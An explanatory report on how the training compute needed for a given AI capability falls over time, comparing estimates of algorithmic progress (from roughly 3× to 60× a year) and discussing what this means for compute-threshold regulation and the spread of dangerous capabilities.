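# Falling compute requirements and the spread of AI training capability

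## Training compute, recipes and the argument in outline

The compute requirement of an AI capability is the amount of calculation needed to train a model with that capability. Once a developer has reached a capability, the requirement tends to fall from year to year because researchers find training methods that get the same result with fewer operations. Each operation also gets cheaper as chips improve. A model that only a few companies could afford to train when it was new may therefore become affordable for smaller firms, universities and governments, and eventually for private individuals.

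AI policy researchers follow this trend because it spreads a useful technology and may also spread dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in computer systems to attack or helping to develop biological weapons. It also matters to lawmakers because some AI laws apply only to models whose training took more than a fixed number of operations.

### Counting the operations in a training run

A language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, consists largely of parameters, or weights. These are numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how the model turns input text into output. Training finds good values for these numbers. The training program feeds the model text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual one and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A large training run does this for trillions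 of tokens.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed in training. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Chip makers advertise a similar-looking figure, FLOP per second, which is a speed, like kilometres per hour.

For most language models a short formula gives a serviceable estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the six comes from. When a token passes through the model, each parameter is used in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The program then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more per parameter.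 Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 10 trillion tokens (10^13) thus takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Another way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. For example, 10,000 chips that each have a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that peak, together perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second. The run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP would take them a little over 17 days. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both methods, and the Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%.

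A model's size alone is a poor guide to its training compute. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and the formula should count only those. A table of open models in *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, puts Trinity Large at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The model has 400 billion parameters, but each of its 17 trillion training tokens used only 13 billion of them. The same table puts Qwen3-8B, which has a fiftieth of the parameters, at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

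The other complication is reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which the model produces many attempts at a problem and the program reinforces those that succeed. Producing the attempts also takes compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one pass through the model to generate each attempt, another to compare it with a reference copy of the model, and then the usual training computation, for a total of roughly ten operations per parameter and token instead of six. How much this matters depends on how long the stage lasts. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues guess that Meta used only about 1% as much compute to fine-tune its largest Llama 3 model as it did for the main run. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length, they cite an estimate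 that the later stages took about 20% of the total compute.

### How error falls as compute grows

The usual measure of error in a language model is the loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Kaplan and colleagues found that every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same proportion, about 11% on their figures. At that rate, halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

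Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, refined the picture by training over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They split the loss into three parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

No amount of compute removes the first term, E, because text is never wholly predictable. The second term shrinks as the model gets more parameters, and the third as it trains on more tokens. The researchers fitted the constants A, B, α and β to their results. A developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade parameters against tokens, and the two groups disagreed about how. The earlier work implied that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow about equally, each by a factor of a little over three.

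They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the formula above, that took 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly the same as the 5.76 × 10^23 they give for Gopher, an earlier model with four times the parameters and about a quarter of the training text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks because its compute was better divided between model size and training data. With the same approach, a developer could now have matched Gopher's performance using less compute, so the compute required for that level of performance had fallen.

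Most people want to know what somebody can do with a model, which is very different from its loss. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, therefore distinguish performance, a measured quantity such as loss, from capability, the set of real problems that the model can solve. Performance improves smoothly, whereas a capability may appear rather suddenly and is harder to predict. Erben and colleagues add that compute partly predicts average success over many tasks but does not reliably predict success at any individual task. Any estimate of the FLOP needed for a capability is therefore approximate, and holds only for the methods in use at the time.

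### Recipes, weights and paid access

Once a company has trained a model with a new capability, other people can gain that capability in three different ways. Lower compute requirements for training directly affect only one of them.

They may learn the training recipe: the model's architecture, the preparation of the data, and the stages and settings of training. They still have to find the chips, data and engineers, and pay for their own training run. Pilz and colleagues stress that a large run is difficult to engineer and that money for compute does not guarantee a good model. But a follower who knows the recipe saves compute by not repeating all the experiments the pioneer usually ran to learn what works. The European Commission lets developers leave such exploratory research out when they add up a model's training compute, so official totals may understate the compute needed to achieve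 a capability the first time. Publication is the simplest way to share a recipe, but companies have become less willing to publish. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. Methods can still spread between companies through leaks, employees who change jobs and independent rediscovery.

Alternatively, the company may release the weights (the trained parameters) as a file that anyone can download and run. Meta did this with Llama 2 in July 2023. Users pay for running the model and for any further training, but Meta has already paid for the original training. The company cannot take the file back or control what people do with it. A thief who copies the weights from a company's servers can use them in much the same way.

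The company may instead keep the weights and sell access through a product or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send questions and receive answers. The customer pays per use, and the company can set conditions and build in safeguards against misuse.

Only followers who train their own model from a recipe have to pay for training, so a fall in the compute requirement lets more of them do so but does not change the price of downloading a model. It also limits what a cautious developer can achieve by restricting access to its models. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argue that dangerous capabilities will spread even if the leading companies restrict access, because others will in time be able to train their own models.

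### An early example: ImageNet

The same post opens with a case from the years before chatbots. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and for a long time it was the standard test for image classifiers, programs that decide what a picture shows. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on it cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The figures come from the Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022), which gives $1,112.6 and $4.6 and calls this a reduction by a factor of 223. (Its own two figures give about 240.)

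Stanford's *DAWNBench* competition on the same task measured price as the cost of renting public cloud computers for long enough to reach 93% "top-5" accuracy, meaning the right label is among the classifier's five best guesses 93% of the time. The cheapest entry cost $12.60 by September 2018 and $7.43 by March 2020. If these entries are comparable with the AI Index's series, most of the saving came within about a year, and later savings were much smaller.

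This is a historical example of a small program with a narrow task. Its cost is also measured in dollars, which reflects both better methods and cheaper hardware, so it doesn't show how fast the FLOP count fell. GPT-3 is a closer parallel, though the evidence is weaker. Pilz and colleagues report that it cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing to train in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

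### The argument in steps

Nobody worries about cheap image classifiers of this sort. The worry concerns what happens when the same fall in cost reaches models that could do serious damage. Pilz and colleagues set out most of the reasoning, and Erben and colleagues supply the part about fixed thresholds. Put together, it runs like this:

1. **A recipe becomes known.** A leading developer trains a model with a new capability, and enough of the method gets out for others to repeat it.
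2. **The compute it needs falls.** Better methods reach the same level with fewer FLOP.
3. **More actors can afford it.** Fewer FLOP, at a lower price for each, bring the training run within budgets that were once far too small.
4. **Some of them are less careful.** They may skip tests for dangerous abilities or guard the weights badly, and a few may want to do harm.
5. **A dangerous level comes within their reach.** What a modest budget can buy keeps rising, and at some point it includes a model that could contribute to a catastrophe.
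6. **A rule fixed in FLOP no longer catches them.** Suppose that a rule applies above 10^25 FLOP and that the capability at first takes 2 × 10^25. After two halvings of the requirement, a follower can train an equally capable model with 5 × 10^24, and the rule does not apply.

Cheaper chips help with the third step of the argument but not the sixth. They lower the price of a FLOP without changing how many FLOP a training run takes, so a follower who benefits only from cheaper hardware still crosses the compute threshold. Reaching the same capability below the threshold requires better methods.

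The first three steps are empirical. Researchers can check whether a method has become public, how much compute a given result takes this year compared with last, and what that compute costs, although secrecy at the leading companies has made all of this harder to measure. Pilz and colleagues start from a simplified model in which every actor's budget stays constant, all actors benefit equally from better methods and cheaper hardware, and nobody can use a model they did not train. They drop each of these assumptions later in the paper, and each can be checked.

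The fourth step is mostly a judgement, because it concerns developers who have not yet appeared, and researchers can study the safety practices only of those who exist today. The fifth step rests partly on evidence and partly on judgement. Researchers can test whether a model finds software flaws or gives useful advice on pathogens, but the results do not establish how much harm would follow in practice or how much would be too much.

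The sixth step follows by simple arithmetic from the rate of decline and the position of the threshold. Whether it means the rule has failed depends on the rule's purpose. It is a problem for a legislator who wants to cover every model above a certain level of danger. Erben and colleagues instead recommend using such thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any given time, in which case the rule no longer needs to cover an older capability that falls below the threshold.

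## How fast the compute requirement falls

In the example of a rule that starts at 10^25 FLOP, the follower falls below the threshold once the compute requirement has halved twice. Estimates of how long two halvings take range from four months to more than two and a half years. Some of this disagreement comes from limited data, and the rest comes from researchers using the term "algorithmic progress" for two different quantities.

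### Catching up and moving ahead

The catch-up rate is the factor by which the minimum compute needed to match an existing capability falls each year. Suppose a leading developer reaches some capability with 10^25 FLOP. If the catch-up rate is 3× a year, the smallest run that matches it needs 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. At 10× a year, the figures are 10^24 and 10^23. Some researchers instead give the halving time, which is about seven and a half months at 3× a year, three and a half months at 10×, and two months at 60×.

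Frontier progress is the rate at which better methods raise what the largest training runs can achieve. Researchers usually measure it using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives an early example. The compute of the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and training methods had become about 25 times as efficient on the paper's test task. Multiplying the two, Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. The figure is meant to show how far someone would have had to scale up the methods of 2012 to get the results of 2018. They called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest, with good reason, since nobody ever made that training run.

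The spread of a capability depends on the catch-up rate, because a follower who wants last year's best model needs to know how much compute it takes to match that model now, not how good next year's best will be. Unlike the pioneer, followers know that the capability is achievable, may know parts of the training recipe, and can train on the stronger model's outputs (distillation). The catch-up rate may therefore be well above the rate of frontier progress. It is also easier to observe, since it takes only a list of models with their release dates, test scores and training compute, although all three are often missing or doubtful.

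### Repeating a fixed task

The simplest way to measure a falling compute requirement is to keep the task fixed. Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute later designs needed to match the 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. For each design, they multiplied the operations per training image by the number of images in one pass through the dataset and the number of passes needed to reach that accuracy. They mostly used existing public code and did little tuning.

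By 2019 the most efficient design, EfficientNet-b0, matched AlexNet's accuracy with one forty-fourth of the compute. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the images, and each pass took half as many operations. Over those seven years, the compute requirement halved every 16 months, falling by a factor of about 1.7 a year. GoogLeNet, an earlier design, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each pass took more than twice as many operations.

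The measured saving depends on details of how the models were trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the same calculation would have given a 30-fold saving. A small change in how the later models adjusted their step size during training often altered their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. The choice of task matters even more. Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold fall in three years for machine translation, which is a halving every six months, and an eightfold fall in about a year for the game of Go, although that came from a single research group. They chose tasks on which everyone agreed the field had made great progress, so the sample leans towards fast rates.

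They nevertheless thought that 44-fold was probably too low as a measure of progress in image classification, because it counts only improvements made after AlexNet. It leaves out the earlier advances that made AlexNet possible and spared its developers from scaling up a hopeless older method. This omission matters for measuring frontier progress but doesn't affect the catch-up rate, since followers start only after the pioneer has succeeded.

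A public contest applies the same idea to language models. In early 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published code that trained the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a loss of 3.28. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that this took the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants in the "speedrun" try to reach the same loss faster on the same hardware. They may change the architecture and the training procedure, but the main track caps the model's active parameters at 124 million, according to *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*.

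The record was down to three minutes by January 2025, stayed there until July, and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months. In May 2026 three Yale students brought it to 81.2 seconds. *modded nanoGPT WR*, by one of the students (djdumpling, 2026), recounts that dozens of failed experiments went into a gain of 0.6 seconds. The latest record on hand is 77.34 seconds, which Wang (2026) reported on X in June. From 45 minutes to 77 seconds is a 35-fold fall in about two years, or between five- and sixfold a year. The time fell 15-fold by January 2025 but only a little over twofold in the 17 months after that.

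These figures measure training time in seconds, and some of the savings come from running the chips more efficiently, for instance by doing part of the arithmetic with less precise numbers, so the number of operations may have fallen less than the time. The contest also uses one very small model, so it can't measure scale-dependent improvements, whose savings grow with the size of the run, and it rewards tricks that work only on this particular test.

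### Adding time to the scaling law

A fixed task gives one number for one task. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, wanted an average for the whole field, and obtained it by adding time to the loss equation of Hoffmann and colleagues. In their version, a model's loss depends on its effective size and effective data:

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(n(Y − Y0))

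D_eff = D × e^(d(Y − Y0))

N and D are still the numbers of parameters and training tokens, Y is the publication date, and Y0 is a reference date. The new constants n and d are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. If n is positive, a recent model performs as though it had more parameters than it has, because its developers use each one better. If d is positive, the model likewise performs as though it had been trained on more text.

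Ho and colleagues fitted the equation's constants to the published losses of 231 language models on three standard collections of text, using each model's date, size and amount of training data. They tried around 90 variants of the equation and compared how well each predicted the losses of models left out of the fit. Their preferred variant omits E, the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because the data were too noisy to estimate it reliably.

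With n and d in hand, the fall in compute follows from C ≈ 6 × N × D. Suppose, with invented numbers, that effective size doubles every 24 months and effective data every 12. After 24 months the first has doubled once and the second twice, so effective compute has grown eightfold. That is three doublings in 24 months, or one every eight months. In general, if the two doubling times are T_N and T_D, effective compute doubles in the time T_C given by

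1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The preferred variant of the paper's statistical model gave 8.4 months, and pooling the ten best variants gave 7.8. Researchers usually quote the result as a 3× reduction per year, and the confidence interval corresponds to a reduction of between 1.8× and a little over 5× per year.

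In the version that Ho and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024, the headline halving time is still eight months, but the interval has widened to about 2 to 22 months, or from 64× a year down to 1.5×. The preferred variant now gives 6.1 months, nearly 4× a year.

One reason is that compute and methods improved over the same years. When every newer model is both larger and better designed, it is hard to estimate how much of the improvement came from each change. The equation also assumes that all developers are equally good at any given date, which is plainly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, called this criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" in a review of the literature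 for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

Assuming one constant rate at every scale is also unsafe. The fitted trend, extended from 2014 to 2023, implies a 22,000-fold saving, but Ho and colleagues point out that their data show no saving even half that large. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that an older type of network needs only about 7.9 times as much compute to match a very small modern model trained with 10^15 FLOP. Using 3× a year to predict how soon a tiny model will match a giant one therefore goes well beyond the evidence. The estimate also covers only pre-training, the main training stage, and stops in 2023, before developers began to train models for long reasoning.

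### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Benchmarks test skills instead of loss, but most of them don't last long. Within a year or two the best models answer nearly everything correctly, and the test can no longer tell them apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by joining many short-lived tests into one long scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

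score = σ(s × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and s sets how steep it is for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The researchers fitted all the capabilities and difficulties at once, from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This lets them compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models' scores link the benchmarks. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, and the capability of the best available model rose by about 0.55 units a year.

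To get from capability to compute, they used a second equation:

C = k × log F + b

C is now capability, F the training compute, and b the quality of the methods. The constant k measures how much capability increases with compute when the methods stay the same. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated it from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, the methods are nearly constant and only the compute varies, so the two effects are easier to separate. The average was k = 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To gain that much capability from compute alone, a developer would have needed e^(0.297/0.168) times as much compute, so the central estimate is about 6× a year.

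Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it produce large errors in the result. The estimates are about 5× and 4× a year for the first two Llama families but 20× for Llama 3.1, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They put the full range at 1× to 50×. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9×. A simple regression on capability, compute and date gave 20×, but like the 2024 paper, it has difficulty separating the effects of compute from those of methods.

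The 6× figure is closer to the rate of frontier progress than to the catch-up rate. It tracks the models that were the most capable when they appeared, and the researchers excluded distilled models, although a government or company trying to catch up has no reason to do without distillation. Including distilled models changed the central estimate only slightly, to about 5×. But developers often don't disclose distillation, so both versions of the data may mislabel some models.

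An appendix to the same paper does measure catching up. The researchers divided the capability scale into overlapping buckets 0.3 units wide. In each bucket, they fitted a line through the first model to arrive and the later ones that set a new record for low compute. The ten buckets gave yearly falls of 2×, 2×, 3×, 5×, 10×, 10×, 20×, 40×, 300× and 400×, with a median of about 10×. They called the method quite unreliable and kept it as a check on the main result.

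Comparing two models can greatly overstate how fast the compute requirement falls. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, the flagship model of Elon Musk's company xAI, and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If the requirement fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of about 244 million (5^12) in a year. Training methods are very unlikely to have improved that fast, so xAI probably used more compute than the result required.

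### Tracing the cheapest model at each level

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) took as its main method one that Ho, Denain and colleagues had put in an appendix. Aaron Scher wrote the post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He argued that looking directly at the models was preferable to a complicated calculation, and that the appendix used more models than the main analysis, whose value of k came from only twelve.

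Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database, with some corrections of his own, and capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of index scores he listed the models that reached or exceeded the score with less compute than any model before them. A line through these record-setters gives the yearly fall. His main results leave out models whose compute estimate was too uncertain:

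| Score to match | Record-setting models | Period | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 – August 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 – April 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | January – September 2025 | 26× |
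| 40 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 16× |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 2× |
| 55 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 6× |

The median is 16× a year. Scher also calculated a weighted geometric mean of 57×, which he rounded to 60×, giving more weight to the scores he trusted and none to the last three. After accounting for the method's weaknesses and earlier research, he expected 20× for the coming year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

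The row for a score of 45 shows a 30,000-fold fall per year, extrapolated from a line that covers less than seven months, during which the requirement falls about 300-fold. The row starts with Grok 3, which took a lot of compute to train. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with what Scher believed was much less compute. Without this row, his own weights would give about 25× instead of 57×, while the median would barely change.

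As a check, Scher compared two Chinese models from the same developer. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B did better on the index with about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, an 11-fold fall. At a rate of 60× a year, that fall would take 7.1 months. This comparison shows that very fast rates occur, but Scher chose the pair partly because both models had been near the record for low compute.

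In the first of several objections in the comments, a reader argued that the result depended on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. Any competent follower would then seem to make enormous progress. Scher reran the analysis without those two models, and the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× while the median stayed at 16×. The commenter withdrew the claim that these models drove the result, but noted that removing just two models had changed the mean considerably and said that the median was the better figure to use.

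The exchange also revealed a gap in the data. OpenAI's o1 is missing because OpenAI has not said how much compute it used. The model probably reached Grok 3's level earlier, and perhaps with less compute, so the fall would look less steep if o1 had set the starting point. The lowest scores have a similar problem. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20, but models that used less compute must have passed at least the lowest of these scores earlier. Scher therefore gave the rows for 5, 10 and 15 less weight.

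Developers may also tune newer models to the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Either would make a small new model look better than it is. Scher accepted this as an important limitation. Ho, Denain and colleagues had looked for the effect in their own data by comparing benchmarks that AI companies advertise results on with those they don't. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the advertised benchmarks, about a fifth of what the best models gain in a year, but the difference was not statistically significant. On that evidence, tuning inflates the estimates somewhat but can't account for most of a tenfold fall.

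The most fundamental objection concerns reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. They can score higher for the same training compute, but each answer takes more compute to produce, so part of the compute requirement moves from training to use. In the pair of models Scher compared, the newer Qwen model wrote about seven times as much text as the older one to complete the same tests. Scher replied that this matters little for catastrophic risk because the absolute cost of a task is small, citing a study in which language models developed working attacks on software for about $24 each. His critic answered that the cost of running the model does matter for economically useful work. A few dollars per attempt is no obstacle to obtaining a dangerous capability, but for a firm that wants to serve millions of customers, a fall in training compute overstates the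 fall in the total bill.

By the end, their views were close. The critic still thought that 16× to 60× overstated the catch-up rate, but agreed that 3× was too low.

### A forecast for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training, then the least of any model at that level. Scher used his estimate to predict that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach 65 with around 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much. His 80% interval ran from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

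His critic took the data at face value and instead forecast around 3 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80% interval of 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. This implies that the compute requirement would fall by a factor of about 13 in the year. The critic added that the test would tend to exaggerate the true catch-up rate, for reasons already given in the comments.

The date has passed, and the original test no longer works because Artificial Analysis has changed the index. Version 4 uses a new scale that lowered all the scores, so a model scoring 65 on it would be stronger than either forecaster had in mind. Settling the question would require scoring DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and the small models released since on the same version of the index, then estimating the training compute of each small model that matched it.

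Even then, the result might not distinguish between the two forecasts, because their central values differ by a factor of only 1.6. It would be a better test of the older figure of 3× a year. At that rate the requirement would still have been about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is outside the critic's interval and towards the upper end of Scher's.

### Which rate to use

The estimate of 3× a year is probably too low for judging who can match an existing model, because it describes pre-training up to 2023 and leaves out the later training stages that have since added much to what models can do. The high estimate of 57× depends heavily on a single row of Scher's table. The medians of the two bucket analyses, about 10× and 16×, use more of the data. However, they don't independently confirm each other, because both analyses draw on Epoch AI's records of recent models and share many of the same errors.

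Ho's review reaches a similar estimate. His best guess is 10× a year for all training compute together, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though he says this guess might change from day to day. He also cites Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), who estimated 3× with an interval of 2× to 40×. Finally, he compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that took about the same training compute and does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. That single comparison gives 2× to 5× a year.

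The width of his interval matters more in practice than its centre. At 10× a year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take 10^23 in two years. The same hundredfold fall takes over six and a half years at 2× a year and about fourteen months at 50×. None of the studies supports assuming that any of these rates will last a decade, since the fast ones come from less than three years of data.

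| Estimate | Period | Fall in compute per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | 1.7× (44-fold in all) | Catching up with AlexNet on one image task |
| GPT-2 speedrun, record as reported by Wang | 2024 – June 2026 | 5× to 6× | Training time on fixed chips for one very small language model |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 3× (1.8× to 5×; in the later version 1.5× to 64×) | Average efficiency of pre-training across published language models |
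| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main estimate | Models up to 2025 | 6× (1× to 50×) | Better methods among the most capable models, close to frontier progress |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, capability buckets | Models up to 2025 | 10× (2× to 400×) | Catch-up rate, median of ten buckets |
| MIRI (Scher), record-setting models | 2023–2025 | 16× (median), 57× (weighted mean) | Catch-up rate on an average of ten benchmarks |
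| MIRI (Scher), overall judgement | The year from December 2025 | 20× (2× to 200×) | Expected catch-up rate |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, as listed by Epoch AI | Published 2025 | 3× (2× to 40×) | Statistical estimate, mostly of pre-training |
| Epoch AI (Ho), overall judgement | Recent years | 10× (2× to 50×) | All training compute, without separating catching up from frontier progress |

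## Where the savings come from and who can use them

The roughly 10× yearly fall in compute requirements comes from several kinds of improvement. Researchers change the model's design and the procedure that adjusts its parameters, prepare better training text, use strong models to teach weaker ones, and add further training after the main stage. A small developer with only the published recipe can get some of these savings in full. Others appear only in very large training runs, or require data or a stronger model that doesn't come with the recipe.

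### Mixture-of-experts, a change of design

In a standard ("dense") language model, every token passes through all the parameters of every layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with many parallel blocks called experts. A small network called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest. If a layer has 64 experts and the router picks four, the layer holds sixteen times as many expert parameters as it uses on each token. *Mixture of Experts* (2025), an explanatory blog post, calls this ratio the sparsity factor. The developer gets much of the benefit of a large model while using only as many FLOP as a small one. Higher sparsity saves more compute, with diminishing returns.

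Estimates of the saving differ widely. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues) puts the saving at about 2×, based on a review of earlier comparisons. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) bases its estimate of 7× on an experiment in which a mixture-of-experts model trained about seven times as fast as a dense model with the same FLOP per token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two further studies, one that found a saving of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and another that found 20× at 10^20. Within each study, the saving grows with the size of the training run.

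The method is public, since DeepSeek and others have published papers on their versions. But the developer's chips must hold all the experts in memory, even though each token uses only a few, and they need fast connections to pass tokens between experts on different chips. Sanderson and colleagues expect, though they did not test it, that a well-tuned dense model is the better choice in small runs, where the router's overhead matters more and the experts have less capacity to specialise.

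### When the saving depends on the size of the run

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers in which mixture-of-experts reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 for a training run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 for a run of 10^25. A university that wants to match a dense model trained with 10^20 FLOP then needs 9.1 × 10^19 FLOP, so the saving is hardly worth the effort. A company that wants to match a dense model trained with 10^25 FLOP needs only 2.5 × 10^24.

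In this example the saving depends on the size of the run, not on who pays for it. If the university could pay for a run of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, it would save as much as the company. A scale-dependent improvement therefore makes a leading model cheaper to match but does little for a developer whose whole budget is 10^20 FLOP.

It also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the scale of training at which researchers measure it. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 in 2026, using better methods. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the company calculates a gain of 3.3×. It could instead train a model with the new methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5×, and the difference between the two figures comes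 from the larger 2026 run.

### What the experiments found

The trend found by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold saving in compute from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which changes produced it. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time, on a model with only 3.6 million parameters. The model was a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. They measured how much compute each variant needed to reach the same loss.

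Most of the savings were small. A newer way of encoding each token's position in the text cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) saved 1.17×. Moving normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the model in a steady range, to an earlier point in each layer saved 1.87×. An optimiser turns measured errors into parameter changes, and AdamW, the usual one, saved 1.67× over an older one. Different schedules for the size of those changes made less than 5% difference.

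The savings also overlapped. The researchers replaced four components at once to recreate an early Transformer. Together, the separate results predicted a saving of 3.55× for the modern version, but curves fitted to the two models' results gave 1.33×, and a direct comparison of individual runs gave 2.7×. The researchers suggest that an old component looks worse when swapped alone into a modern design than it was among the parts it was built to work with. Developers and forecasters often multiply published savings together, which can overstate the total considerably.

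The scaling experiments, however, showed that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the standard network for language before 2017, grows with compute. The researchers trained both at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. Above the floor that more compute can't remove, the Transformer's loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) and the LSTM's to C^(−0.067), where C is training compute. When a Transformer's compute rises tenfold, an LSTM's must rise about 24-fold to match its loss, because 10^(0.093/0.067) ≈ 24. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute. It was 7.9× for the tiny models in the earlier comparison and 29× at the lowest loss the researchers compared. The early and modern Transformers, by contrast, had almost the same exponent.

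The other scale-dependent change was Hoffmann and colleagues' correction of the balance between parameters and training text. A formula derived by Gundlach and colleagues puts the compute saving, relative to the proportions Kaplan and colleagues had recommended, at about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP, 3.4× at 10^22 and 7.3× at 10^23. A small developer can adopt the correction for free by reading the paper, but it saves little compute at small scales.

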